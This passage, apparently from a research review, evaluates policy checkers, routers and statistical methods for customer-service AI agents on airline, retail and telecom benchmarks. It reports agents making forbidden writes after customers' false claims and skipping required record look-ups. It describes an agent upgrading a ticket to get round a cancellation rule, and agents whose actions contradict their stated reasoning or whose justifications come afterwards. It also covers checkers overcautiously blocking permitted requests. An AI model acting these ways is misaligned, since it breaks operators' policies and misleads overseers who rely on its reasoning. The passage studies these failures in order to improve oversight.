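The earlier check, at every message, did slightly better in a test with more manipulative customers. On 20 airline tasks, customers made false claims to obtain forbidden writes. They succeeded in 20.0 percent of runs without a check, 12.5 percent with the check before writes and 8.7 percent with the check at every message. The last two figures differ by only three runs out of 80.

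### Who should hold the graph

Since the graph contains the procedure, an operator might skip the checker and simply put the graph in the agent's prompt. The developers tried this, and they also tried the checker with the ordinary policy text instead of the graph. They used all 50 airline tasks but only 40 tasks each from retail and telecom, so the baselines differ from those above. The pass^4 scores in percent were:

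| Setup | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.0 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Agent has the graph, no checker | 48.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Checker has the policy text only | 52.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Checker has the graph | 62.0 | 72.5 | 67.5 |

Giving the agent the graph lowered its retail score from 57.5 to 35.0 percent, or from 23 tasks to 14. All of the loss came from action tasks. The developers don't explain the drop. The agent may have handled permitted requests worse because it had to keep track of its place among 104 nodes while talking to the customer. This setup also removed the saved position and the hold on writes, so the comparison can't show which missing part mattered most.

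The other comparison is more informative about timing. When the checker ran just as often but had only the policy text, it scored 35.0 percent in telecom, compared with 32.5 percent for the check before writes on the same 40 tasks. Checking earlier therefore helped little until the checker also had an explicit procedure and a record of the agent's progress. An operator who only moves an existing check to every customer message shouldn't expect the large telecom gain.

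The checker also makes mistakes. Of 160 telecom runs, 18 failed. In ten of these, the checker told the agent to transfer the customer to a human even though a permitted repair was still available. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was needed but never made it.

### Only in difficult conversations

Running every check on every conversation may be wasteful if most requests are simple. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes an agent that stays on an ordinary path until a router, a short extra model call, classifies the conversation as complex.

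The router uses the same model as the agent, without tools and with limited reasoning, and answers with one word, SIMPLE or COMPLEX. In retail, its prompt tells it to answer COMPLEX if the customer wants more than one thing, gives a fallback ("otherwise refund me"), or makes a request where one action might block another. When unsure, it should choose COMPLEX. The router runs again at each customer message, because the agent may discover that a request is complicated only after reading the records.

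Once the router outputs COMPLEX, the conversation stays on the careful path until it ends. This prevents a later, short message such as "yes, go ahead" from returning the agent to the ordinary path just before a risky write.

On the careful path, the agent's prompt encourages it to raise conflicts with the customer before acting. Messages and read calls go straight through. When the agent proposes a write, the software pauses and the same model reviews the call with more reasoning. It considers the customer's other requests, whether the details are exact, and whether the customer has set a condition that still applies. It can then keep the call, correct it, ask the customer or drop it. The prompt also tells the model not to replace a valid write with another request for confirmation.

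The system has other safeguards, including one that pushes the agent to act when it asks again for a confirmation it already has, and one that blocks writes that contradict the retail records. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the second look and these safeguards.

One retail customer wanted each of two orders refunded to the other's payment method or, if that was impossible, to its original one. The ordinary agent tried the swap, after which the fallback was no longer available. On the careful path, the agent refunded both orders to their original payment methods.

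### What happened to routine requests

For the test, a model read four transcripts of the ordinary agent on each of the 114 retail tasks and looked for conflicting demands, such as several writes that had to be coordinated. It found them in at least two transcripts for 61 tasks. The researchers then ran each task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. In the table, the figures for the other 53 tasks come from subtracting the 61 from the total:

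| Simulated customer / agent | 61 conflicting tasks | Other 53 tasks | All 114 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 | 67 → 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 / GPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 | 96 → 89 |
| Gemini 3.5 / Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 | 89 → 93 |

The agent did better on the conflicting tasks in all three setups. But with GPT 5.5, it gained five of those tasks and lost 12 of the others, a net loss of seven. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* explains the mixed totals by saying that routine tasks dilute the benefit, but dilution can't explain a net loss because it would only make the gain smaller.

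The paper reports that every retail task sent to the careful path was one of the 61, but it gives detailed routing counts only for the first setup. If the same is true of the GPT 5.5 setup, the other tasks never received the extra checks, so the checks can't have caused the loss by interfering with routine requests. If the loss was instead chance variation between runs, gains of four to eight tasks could be chance too.

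In the first setup, the router also chose the careful path much less often than its prompt suggests. It sent only 29 of the 244 runs on conflicting tasks down that path, so most of these runs got no second look.

The study therefore doesn't show that checking routine requests does harm. *PolicyGuard* offers more direct evidence because its checker examined every write. GPT 5.4 consistently completed five action tasks with or without the checker, but Gemini sometimes failed permitted requests after an overly strict block. The risk seems to depend on how often the checker blocks valid writes, which an operator can measure on ordinary requests.

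On the airline tasks, the routed agent did better overall, rising from 34 to 39 of 50 with Gemini 3.5 and from 37 to 42 with GPT 5.5. The router's prompt is more cautious here and requires clear evidence of at least two changes that the agent will actually carry out. It instructs the router to answer SIMPLE for requests that the agent will probably refuse, such as a cancellation outside the rules.

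Under this prompt, the passenger with the economy ticket stays on the ordinary path. The router scores the request as if the agent will refuse it, so nothing checks the write if the agent gives in. This kind of difficulty score finds requests that are hard to coordinate, but the passenger's request is simple and dangerous. An operator worried about forbidden cancellations would do better to have the cancellation tool trigger the check.

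### Money and delay

Most published costs are hard to compare because the agents, tasks and prices differ. *PolicyGuard* and *PolicyGuide* are the most comparable, since both report airline tests with GPT 5.4 as agent and checker. The table shows what checking adds per conversation, compared with each study's own agent without a check, and the gain in pass^4. The smaller checker is GPT 5.4-mini.

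| Check | Checks | Extra cost | Extra time | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writes | 1.27 | about $0.01 | 13 s | 12 |
| Before writes, smaller checker | 1.08 | about $0.003 | 0.4 s | 6 |
| Every customer message | 7.56 | $0.40 | 174 s | 16 |

Checking every message costs about 36 times as much as checking before writes and adds about 13 times the delay. The two costs aren't measured in quite the same way. The $0.40 for checking every message covers only the checker, while the figure for write checks is the difference between two total bills and includes any longer conversations. This mismatch is too small to explain a 36-fold gap.

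The timing of the delays also differs. With a check before a write, the customer usually waits once, after confirming, for a median of about eight seconds if the check passes. Checking every message adds 174 seconds over seven or eight checks, or about 23 seconds per message, even when the message only supplies a reservation number. This lengthens a whole airline conversation from 36 seconds to about three and a half minutes.

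The check before writes adds more time with other models. It lengthened the average airline conversation from 39 to 58 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It added between one and two cents in cost with Claude and under one cent with Gemini.

When every message is checked, roughly 70 percent of the cost of each call comes from the checker's output, which is about 2,200 to 2,500 tokens of reasoning and instructions. The policy and graph are long, but they don't change between calls, so the model provider can reuse 86 to 88 percent of the input at a lower price. Shortening the checker's output would save more than shortening the policy, although writing out its path through the graph may be part of why the checker works.

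Checking with code avoids the model call but can still raise the bill if the agent keeps retrying blocked calls. In the same airline tests, ToolGuard's programs added less than half a cent per conversation with GPT 5.4. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they added nearly six cents because of such retries, more than three times as much as the second model did.

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* reports times but no prices for the routed agent. In eight retail tasks that the agent rescued, the average conversation grew from 36 to 74 seconds, while the number of customer messages rose only from 6.3 to 7.0. In five rescued airline tasks, the average fell from 416 to 336 seconds, but the drop came from one very long failed conversation. Without that task, the average rose from 272 to 322 seconds. All of these tasks were selected afterward because the agent succeeded, so the averages don't show how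 long a typical conversation takes.

The cost of each additional success is a more useful figure for an operator. On a single attempt, the check before writes raised airline success from 64.0 to 71.0 percent, at about 16 cents per additional solved conversation. The check at every message raised it to 77.5 percent, at about $3 per additional solved conversation. In telecom, the check at every message cost $0.56 per conversation and raised successes on the 40 test tasks from 79 to 142 of 160 runs, or about $1.40 per additional success. In retail, the same check cost $0.34 per conversation, and the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

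An operator could use the graph for troubleshooting and a check before writes for refunds and cancellations. This would avoid running seven checks when a passenger only asks to cancel a ticket, but neither study tested the combination.

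## When the reasoning does not change the action

Extra reasoning is worthwhile only if it sometimes changes what the agent does. An agent can write several hundred words about a passenger's ticket and still wrongly cancel it. The wrong call looks the same in the log whatever caused it, but the fix depends on where the reasoning failed.

### Six ways to cancel the same ticket

Suppose the agent cancels the uninsured economy ticket although none of the four grounds applies. Its reasoning could have failed in any of these ways:

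| Failure | Reasoning before the call |
|---|---|
| No check | "The passenger has confirmed, so I will process the cancellation." |
| Wrong facts | "The passenger booked yesterday, so the 24-hour rule applies." |
| Wrong verdict | "No ground applies, but the passenger is in a difficult position, so I can cancel." |
| Contradicted verdict | "No ground applies. Do not cancel." |
| Detour around the rule | "Business passengers may always cancel, so I will upgrade this ticket first." |
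| Justification afterwards | A plausible argument for a cancellation that the model was going to make anyway |

Several of the service cases described earlier fit this list. The agent in the garden hose case made no check because its thought left out the rule that the shop cancels only whole orders. The DeepSeek agent relied on a wrong fact when it treated an old booking as less than 24 hours old. In eight of the 160 telecom runs in *PolicyGuide*, the agent contradicted its own verdict by saying that the case needed a transfer to a human and then never making the transfer.

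An agent that upgrades an economy ticket in order to cancel it is following the airline's policy, which permits an upgrade followed by a cancellation. An airline that wants its economy tickets to stay uncancellable would still consider this a failure. More reasoning could make it more common, because the agent has to connect two sections of the policy to find this option. To prevent it, the airline would have to change the text, for example by making the rule that allows business tickets to be cancelled depend on the cabin at the time of booking.

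Coaching an insured passenger towards a covered reason would be a less innocent detour, since every condition would then hold on paper.

An operator can find most of these failures by comparing the agent's text with the record, the policy and the call. A justification the agent writes after it has already chosen is harder to find, because it can read exactly like reasoning that led to the choice.

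### From the stated decision to the call

Poker makes it easier to separate a wrong verdict from a contradicted one, because a program can compute a reference decision for every hand. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em against each other. The reference compares two numbers. Equity is the hand's chance of winning, which a program estimated from 500 simulated deals. Pot odds are the price of staying in the hand:

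pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

A player should fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is clearly above them, and call if the two are close.

Wang first measured how often the models acted against the decision they had just stated. The answer depended heavily on how the program found that decision:

| Model | Decision inferred from free text | Decision on a labelled line |
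|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | — | 1.4% |

For the first column, the program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. Models often mention an action only to reject it, so the program often picked the wrong action. For the second column, the models had to write their decision on a separate line in a fixed format. The apparent contradictions almost disappeared with this format, although DeepSeek-Reasoner produced a usable line in only 62 percent of its responses.

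The same mistake is easy to make with service agents. When an agent weighs cancelling against refusing, its note mentions both, so a simple search would find contradictions that aren't there. Ending the note with a line such as "Decision: do not cancel" avoids the problem.

### From the reasoning to the stated decision

The poker models went wrong more often before they reached a decision. To find out where, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write four labelled lines on every turn: its estimate of equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Of the model's 2,032 decisions, 1,928 had all four lines, and 62.1 percent of those matched the reference.

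Wang could trace 653 of the errors to a cause, and repeated the test with DeepSeek-Reasoner, which made 466 such errors:

| Cause | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

An input counted as wrong if the model's equity estimate was more than 0.15 away from the simulated value. A rule counted as misapplied if the estimate was reasonable and the rule correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one hand, Claude put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and wrote that it should raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. It then called, saying the hand had only "marginal strength".

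Claude misapplied the rule 218 times, and all but one of these errors were too cautious. Difficulty comparing two numbers would cause errors in both directions, so arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. Claude seems to have followed a general impression of the hand instead of the rule.

A service agent would make the same kind of error if it found that none of the four grounds for cancellation applied, then cancelled out of sympathy. The direction of the error may not carry over from poker, though. A cautious poker player calls where the rule says raise, but a service agent has one tendency to refuse and another to please the customer, and we can't tell from the experiment which is stronger.

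The reference is a simple rule rather than perfect poker, so the 62.1 percent is weak evidence of how well Claude plays. The misapplication count is more reliable because it compares Claude's decision with Claude's own numbers and statement of the rule. The labelled lines may also have changed how Claude reasoned.

### A calculation that the model does not use

An earlier experiment found a much larger knowing-doing gap, a model's failure to act on what it knows. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, on bandit problems. In these, the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each with an unknown average reward.

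A standard method called UCB scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it. Untried buttons come first. The researchers told the model to write out the method, compute the scores and press the button with the highest one. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even if the exact numbers were off.

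The model calculated correctly in 87 percent of cases according to the paper's main text, and 89 percent according to its appendix. But it both calculated correctly and pressed the best button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

The paper describes these two figures as shares of the correct calculations. But their row in its chart adds up to 87 percent, so they look like shares of all decisions. If so, about 24 percent of correct calculations led to the matching action and about 67 percent led to the familiar button, close to the 64 percent that the paper's introduction gives for the familiar button. On either reading, at least three in four correct calculations did not lead to the matching action.

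The poker models contradicted themselves in under 2 percent of decisions, which seems to disagree with the bandit study because the two studies measured different things. Wang compared the action with a decision the model had stated, while Schmied and colleagues compared it with a calculation. A model that computes the right scores and then concludes "I'll stay with red" counts as knowing but not doing in the bandit study, but in the poker study it would count as misapplying a rule and then acting consistently. Gemma2 is also older and smaller than the models service agents use now.

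### Reasoning helps agents act more than it helps them hold back

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured the gap for tool calls in general, outside customer service. Of their 1,076 tasks, 310 need external tools, for example to get live weather data; 398 need none, such as a translation the model can do itself; and 368 mix the two. In one setting, the model only had to say which tools each task needed. In the other, it worked on the same task freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it called.

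To see whether judgement ran ahead of action, they subtracted one kind of mismatch from the other:

gap = share judged right but acted on wrongly − share judged wrong but acted on rightly

On tasks that need a tool, Qwen3-235B had a gap of 42.6 percentage points without reasoning, and its reasoning version had a gap of 2.0. Because the gap is a difference, it can be small even when a model makes many errors. GPT-4o had a gap of zero on the mixed tasks because it got only the judgement right on 4.9 percent of them and only the action right on another 4.9 percent, but it got both wrong on 89.4 percent.

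The first term alone is more informative. It gives the percentage of tasks where the model judged the need for tools correctly and then acted wrongly:

| Model | Needs a tool, without → with reasoning | Needs no tool, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 43.9 → 4.3 | 1.8 → 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3 → 6.1 | 23.1 → 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.4 → 6.8 | 27.1 → 27.4 |

Reasoning made this failure less common for all three models when they should have called a tool, but more common for two of them when they should not have called any. The third model's failure rate did not change in the latter case.

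Part of the increase occurred because the models judged more of these tasks correctly with reasoning, so they had more chances to act against a correct judgement. But the rate at which they did so also rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a tool in 79 percent of the no-tool tasks it judged correctly without reasoning, and in 94 percent with it. For Qwen3-235B, the share rose from 22 to 81 percent.

Refusing the passenger also requires the agent to hold back, so an operator might worry that reasoning helps an agent more with permitted writes than with refusals. The comparison is loose, because an unnecessary tool call in these tasks wastes a little time but isn't forbidden, whereas the airline's policy explicitly forbids some cancellations. Li, Yue and colleagues also collected the judgement and the action in separate runs, so a model that called an unneeded tool may not have written in that run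 that it shouldn't.

### When the choice settles before the reasons

Even if the text, the verdict and the call all agree, the text may not have produced the call. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. The model moved through a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, it could see the whole grid and wrote out its reasoning.

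The researchers estimated what the model "believed" about its position, the key and the door from its internal activations, using small classifiers. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it chose. They then defined the belief-action gap as

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

with both values calculated from the model's estimated beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The classifiers could read the model's position less accurately after it had reasoned, so a sharper picture of the grid does not explain the improvement.

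The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers estimated the values from the model's own moves, separately before and after reasoning. The estimated values predicted 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after it. Guessing among the four directions would predict 25 percent, so some of the gap before reasoning may reflect poorly estimated values.

In a second test, which is more relevant to justifications, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing 49 percent of the way through the text. They could also identify where the model committed to a move in the text for 753 decisions. In 752 of these, the preferred move had already stopped changing by that point, typically 523 tokens earlier.

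About half of the reasoning therefore came after the choice. The first half still appeared to influence that choice. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and when the researchers transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the forced move tended to follow the transplanted text. The second half may be a check on the choice rather than an excuse for it, just as a person who sees the answer early may go over it again and change it if they find a mistake.

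If a service agent worked the same way, it might lean towards cancelling while still reading the passenger's plea, and checking the four grounds would come too late to change the decision. None of these experiments involved a customer or a written policy, so this is only a possibility. The reasoning could also leave out the factor that decided the outcome. Wang cites controlled experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, in which misleading features of a prompt changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. The passenger's insistence could likewise influence the agent's decision without appearing in its note.

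### Near misses: the right result without the check

An agent can also skip the check and still get the right result. Suppose a passenger says the ticket is business class and asks to cancel. The agent cancels without opening the reservation, and the ticket is in fact business class. The final database is correct, so the agent gets full marks on the benchmark. If the passenger had been mistaken or lying, the agent would have cancelled a ticket that the policy does not allow it to cancel.

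Rabinovich and colleagues named this a near miss in a 2026 paper of that title, and they count the runs in which it happens. *PolicyGuard* and *PolicyGuide* adopt the idea but count the write calls an agent makes without first making a read call that the policy requires, so a run with three writes can contribute up to three near misses. *PolicyGuide* takes the list of required reads from ToolGuard's programs.

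These rates are the closest thing to a count of the "no check" failure in customer service. For the airline action tasks, *PolicyGuard* reports the following percentages of executed writes:

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard's programs | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 22.2 | 15.9 |

Without a check, GPT 5.4 made a third of its writes without a required look-up. The separate checker lowered the rate for all three agents, most of all for Claude. (The paper's "8.5 times" reduction for Claude compares the checker with ToolGuard. Compared with no check, the reduction is 3.5 times.)

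*PolicyGuard* attributes ToolGuard's higher rates to agents that changed the details of a blocked call and tried again without looking anything up. Part of the difference may also be harmless, because ToolGuard's programs fetch records themselves and those look-ups don't appear in the agent's transcript. A write could therefore count as unchecked even though a program had just checked it.

### Why two papers disagree about the same checker

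*PolicyGuide* measured near misses again with GPT 5.4 and got a different answer for the airline. The percentages of writes without a required look-up were:

| Check | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Before write calls (*PolicyGuard*) | 32.5 | 47.3 |
| At every customer message (*PolicyGuide*) | 15.6 | 34.7 |

In the later paper, the check before writes raised the airline rate by seven points, whereas in the earlier paper it lowered the rate by almost five. The same research group wrote both papers, and in each of the four trials the unchecked agent has the same success rate in both, as does *PolicyGuard*. The group therefore seems to have counted the same conversations in two ways.

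The denominators differ. *PolicyGuide* counts only successful writes in runs that ended in the right result. *PolicyGuard* counts all executed writes on action tasks and mentions no such restriction. An invented example with 100 writes on each side shows how both papers can be right:

| Writes without a required look-up | No check | Checker before writes |
|---|---|---|
| In successful runs | 15 of 60 (25%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
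| In failed runs | 19 of 40 (48%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| In all runs | 34 of 100 (34%) | 29 of 100 (29%) |

In this example, the checker mostly removes unsupported writes from runs that fail anyway. The total number of unsupported writes falls, but their rate among successful runs rises.

A near miss requires a right result, so the count restricted to successful runs fits the definition better. That count shows no sign that the check before writes reduces near misses for GPT 5.4, and little evidence that it increases them. The agent succeeded in about 45 of 104 airline action runs without the checker and 46 with it. If each successful run contained one or two writes, the seven-point difference is three to seven calls. For Claude, whose rate fell furthest, only the count over all writes is available.

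The retail result for the check at every customer message is based on more data. With this check, the agent skipped a required look-up in 59 of 170 writes, compared with 80 of 169 with the check before writes. This fits the design, since a checker that follows the conversation can prompt the agent to do the look-up before it proposes anything.

Near-miss rates cover only writes, so they don't count an agent that correctly refuses the passenger on a hunch. A look-up also doesn't prove that the agent used what it found. If ToolGuard's programs require look-ups that the policy doesn't need, the rates are too high. ToolGuard blocked many permitted writes when it guarded the agents directly, so its list of required look-ups may well be too strict.

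### Right results in the wrong order

In telecom, the near-miss rate was zero with and without the checks. *PolicyGuide* attributes this to the measure, because the list of required look-ups can't express what the customer has said or whether the repairs happened in the right order. Two of the researchers therefore wrote a stricter standard, first separately and then together. It covers identifying the customer, diagnosing before fixing, getting consent, making the repairs in order and testing the result. They applied it to 160 runs of each setup:

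| Setup | Right result | Right result and procedure | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 79 | 28 | 35% |
| Check before write calls | 88 | 21 | 24% |
| Check at every message, policy text only | 104 | 68 | 65% |
| Agent has the graph, no checker | 78 | 63 | 81% |
| Check at every message, with the graph | 142 | 90 | 63% |

Without a check, the agent broke the procedure somewhere in nearly two thirds of its successful runs. Most of the violations were probably small, because the agent still met 86 percent of the individual requirements in those runs.

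The agent that had the procedure in its own prompt fixed the phone no more often than the agent without it, but more than twice as many of its runs followed the procedure. A benchmark that scores only the result would not show this difference.

Whether the result or the checks matter more depends on the operator. A customer whose phone works again may not care whether the agent tested the signal first. But an airline needs its agent to open a reservation before cancelling it, because the next passenger may not be telling the truth.

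### What has narrowed the gap

In the poker study, Wang told Claude Haiku 4.5 to apply the rule mechanically to its own numbers, to add no caveats about the hand, and to raise whenever the rule required it. This instruction cut misapplications of the rule by about half, from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6 to 68.8 percent. It reduced the model's excess caution but did not eliminate it, since 96.4 percent of the remaining misapplications were still too cautious.

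Just stating the rule in the prompt did much less. Claude matched the reference in 54.6 percent of decisions with the rule in its prompt, compared with 53.1 percent with a minimal prompt and 61.0 percent when it reasoned step by step without the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest with the rule, out of the four prompts Wang compared. The prompts that included the rule didn't also ask for written reasoning, which may be why the rule helped so little.

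An airline could similarly instruct the agent to refuse if none of the four grounds applies, whatever the passenger's circumstances. This would suit the cancellation rule because its conditions are clear. It would work less well for the ambiguous clause on delay certificates, since an agent that mechanically applies a misreading makes the same mistake every time.

Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding them for the results of their button presses and letting them develop their own reasoning. Both models chose better, and the smaller one tried 12 percent more of the buttons. The paper describes this as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but it measures rewards and exploration, which can improve without the choices following the written calculations any more closely. The 87 percent figure also comes from the 27-billion-parameter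 model, which they did not train.

A simpler change helped that larger model more. When the setup made it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. This helped because the model's main failure had been leaving buttons untried.

Separate checkers and gates do something similar for service agents, since they can stop a forbidden cancellation whatever the agent's reasoning was. An operator could also make the agent's verdict binding, so that the software never sends a cancellation after the line "Decision: do not cancel". This would take little work, but it would catch only actions that contradict the stated verdict, and these made up less than 2 percent of the poker decisions. It would not have helped in the eight telecom runs where the agent announced a transfer and then failed to make it.

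## How to tell whether the policy check did the work

An operator who adds a policy check and then sees fewer forbidden cancellations can't yet conclude that the check caused the drop. Adding a check usually also gives the agent new instructions, makes it write more before it acts, and gives it a second chance to decide before the cancellation goes through. Any of these might help even if the agent never compares the passenger's ticket with the four grounds for cancelling. On a small set of tasks, the drop might also be due to chance.

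### Five versions of the same agent

To separate these explanations, an operator can run five versions of the agent, called arms, on the same tasks with the same model, tools and simulated customer:

| Arm | What the agent gets | Explanation removed if the full check does better |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | The policy and the usual prompt | The agent would have done as well anyway |
| Instructions only | New guidance, such as a worked cancellation example, but no required check | The guidance was enough |
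| Uninformative pause | The guidance, and software that returns a write call with "Please reconsider" | Any second chance would have helped |
| Equal extra text | The guidance, and an order to write as much as the full check would, but about the itinerary | Any extra writing would have helped |
| Full check | The guidance, and a check of the four grounds before the write | — |

The important comparisons are between the full check and each of the three middle arms. If the agent does as well with the instructions alone, for example, the operator can keep them and drop the check. The pause should interrupt the agent about as often as the full check does, because more interruptions give the agent more chances to change course. The pause also needs testing on each model, since flags without content did as much as JevAct's full check for one agent and almost nothing for another.

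*Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) uses a similar design for tools in general. It starts with a model that only reasons, then adds the prompt format for tool calls, then calls that return nothing useful, and finally working tools, so that each step changes one thing. A think tool never returns anything useful, so the equivalent control would be a call in which the agent may write only a fixed phrase.

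Studies of policy checks rarely include all the arms needed to isolate the check's effect. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules before a write and asks the customer to confirm the exact action. On a corrected set of airline tasks, a Qwen3 agent scored 58.0 percent without the safeguard, 68.0 percent with the reminder, 68.7 percent with the confirmation and 78.7 percent with both. On retail tasks, either part alone raised the score from 66.9 percent to above 80 percent, but both together raised it only to 77.7 percent. These arms separate the effects of the reminder and the confirmation, but none tested an uninformative pause, so they can't show how much of the gain came from simply stopping before the write.

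*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* argues that its gains did not come from longer conversations, because the extra turns clustered around risky writes. That clustering shows where the extra text was added, but only a control condition with equally long, irrelevant text would show whether its content mattered.

### Refusals and permitted writes

An agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score on refusal tasks and zero on action tasks. A combined score hides this trade-off, as an invented example with 24 refusal tasks and 26 action tasks shows:

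| Agent | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Action tasks (of 26) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 16 | 14 | 60% |
| Refuses everything | 24 | 0 | 48% |
| With a strict check | 24 | 8 | 64% |
| With a lenient check | 18 | 14 | 64% |

The two checks have the same combined score. The strict one stops every forbidden write but makes the agent fail six permitted requests it used to complete. The lenient one stops two forbidden writes the agent used to make, without causing it to fail any more permitted requests.

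The combined score also depends on the mix of tasks. If only one in twenty of an airline's real requests were forbidden and the success rates stayed the same, the plain agent would handle about 54 percent of requests correctly, the agent with the lenient check 55 percent, and the agent with the strict check only 34 percent. An operator might still prefer the strict check if a wrong cancellation does far more harm than a wrong refusal, but needs both scores to decide.

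Separate scores rest on fewer tasks, and a single rule may have hardly any. Koren and colleagues had two models judge which policy items the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench challenge. Only 31 percent of the items had three or more tasks challenging them according to one model, and 46 percent according to the other. An airline that mainly worries about cancellations would do well to write more cancellation tasks of its own, including some for business passengers and for passengers whose insurance covers their reason for cancelling.

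### A rise from 0.37 to 0.57

Anthropic's post on the think tool reports that the tool and the optimized prompt together raised airline success from 0.37 to 0.57. Suppose each figure came from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, with the two groups of runs independent. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be

SE = √(0.37 × 0.63 / 50 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 50) ≈ 0.098

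The gain of 0.20 is about two standard errors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.39, or less than one extra task to nearly twenty. This result makes pure luck unlikely but gives little information about the size of the effect.

Smaller gains are much harder to distinguish from chance. On 50 tasks, a difference of 2 percentage points is a single task, or about a fifth of a standard error. For that difference to reach two standard errors, each arm would need around 5,000 tasks, each attempted once.

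### What repeated attempts and pairing change

Anthropic ran each task several times, since its table goes up to five attempts. Repeating attempts reduces the effect of random variation in the agent's results on the same task, but a different set of 50 tasks might still have been easier or harder.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of both. If p is the agent's chance of success on a given task, pass^1 estimates the average of p, and pass^2, the chance of two successes in a row, estimates the average of p². Therefore

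variation between tasks = pass^2 − (pass^1)²

variation between attempts = pass^1 − pass^2

The plain agent's success rate is 0.332 for one attempt and 0.206 for two attempts both succeeding, which gives a variance of 0.096 between tasks and 0.126 between attempts at the same task. For the agent with the tool and the prompt, rates of 0.584 and 0.444 give variances of 0.103 and 0.140. Running five attempts per task divides only the variance between attempts by five. The standard error of the table's 0.252 gain therefore falls from 0.096 with one attempt to 0.071 with five, and would still be 0.063 with unlimited attempts.

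Both agents faced the same 50 tasks, so a hard task lowers both scores, and comparing the agents task by task cancels part of the variation between tasks. If the question is only whether the second agent does better on these particular tasks, only the variation between attempts matters, and the standard error is about 0.033. The gain is more than seven times that, so luck can't explain Anthropic's result. But without an instructions-only arm, the result doesn't show whether the tool or the prompt produced the gain.

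When each task is attempted once per arm, the reliability of a gain depends on how many tasks changed in each direction. A net gain of ten tasks out of 50 is 2.9 standard errors if the agent gained 12 tasks and lost two, but only 1.9 if it gained 20 and lost ten.

*ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) compares setups of a general assistant outside customer service. On 53 tasks, a more elaborate setup turned six right answers wrong and four wrong answers right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four, so the net loss of two tasks could easily be chance. A later version got one more task right than the original, which Mittal considers too small a gain to support a broad claim.

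Many papers instead print a confidence interval for each method. *Prefix Executability* (2026) points out that, for its own airline and retail results, those intervals don't measure the uncertainty of a paired difference, and a single run per task can't show how much results vary from run to run. Results can still vary when the model's sampling temperature is set to zero, which should make its output as repeatable as possible. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of zero wherever the model allowed it, ran every task five times, and still found that agents often failed tasks they could solve.

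### Wrong answers in the answer key

Statistical analysis can't correct for a benchmark that marks the right action as wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard page that leaves out the 24 faulty airline tasks, lists answer keys that require cancelling flights the policy forbids cancelling. On such a task, an agent that checks the four grounds for cancellation and refuses would fail, while one that cancels the flight would pass.

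The best score on Princeton's leaderboard is 58.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 83.1 percent on the 26 clean ones. The two scores may come from different agents, and the excluded tasks may also have been harder. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose across their agents on the clean tasks, but consistency did not improve reliably. The clean set is also smaller, so each task now counts for almost four percentage points.

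Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks instead of dropping them. By their estimate, the faults had capped scores at about 70 percent in airline and 92 percent in retail. They also found that 31 of 50 airline scripts and 53 of 115 retail scripts lacked necessary detail. One customer, for example, asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one of them. The researchers repaired both the keys and the scripts, and tested their safeguard on the old and new versions. The average success rates over three runs, in percent without and with the safeguard, were:

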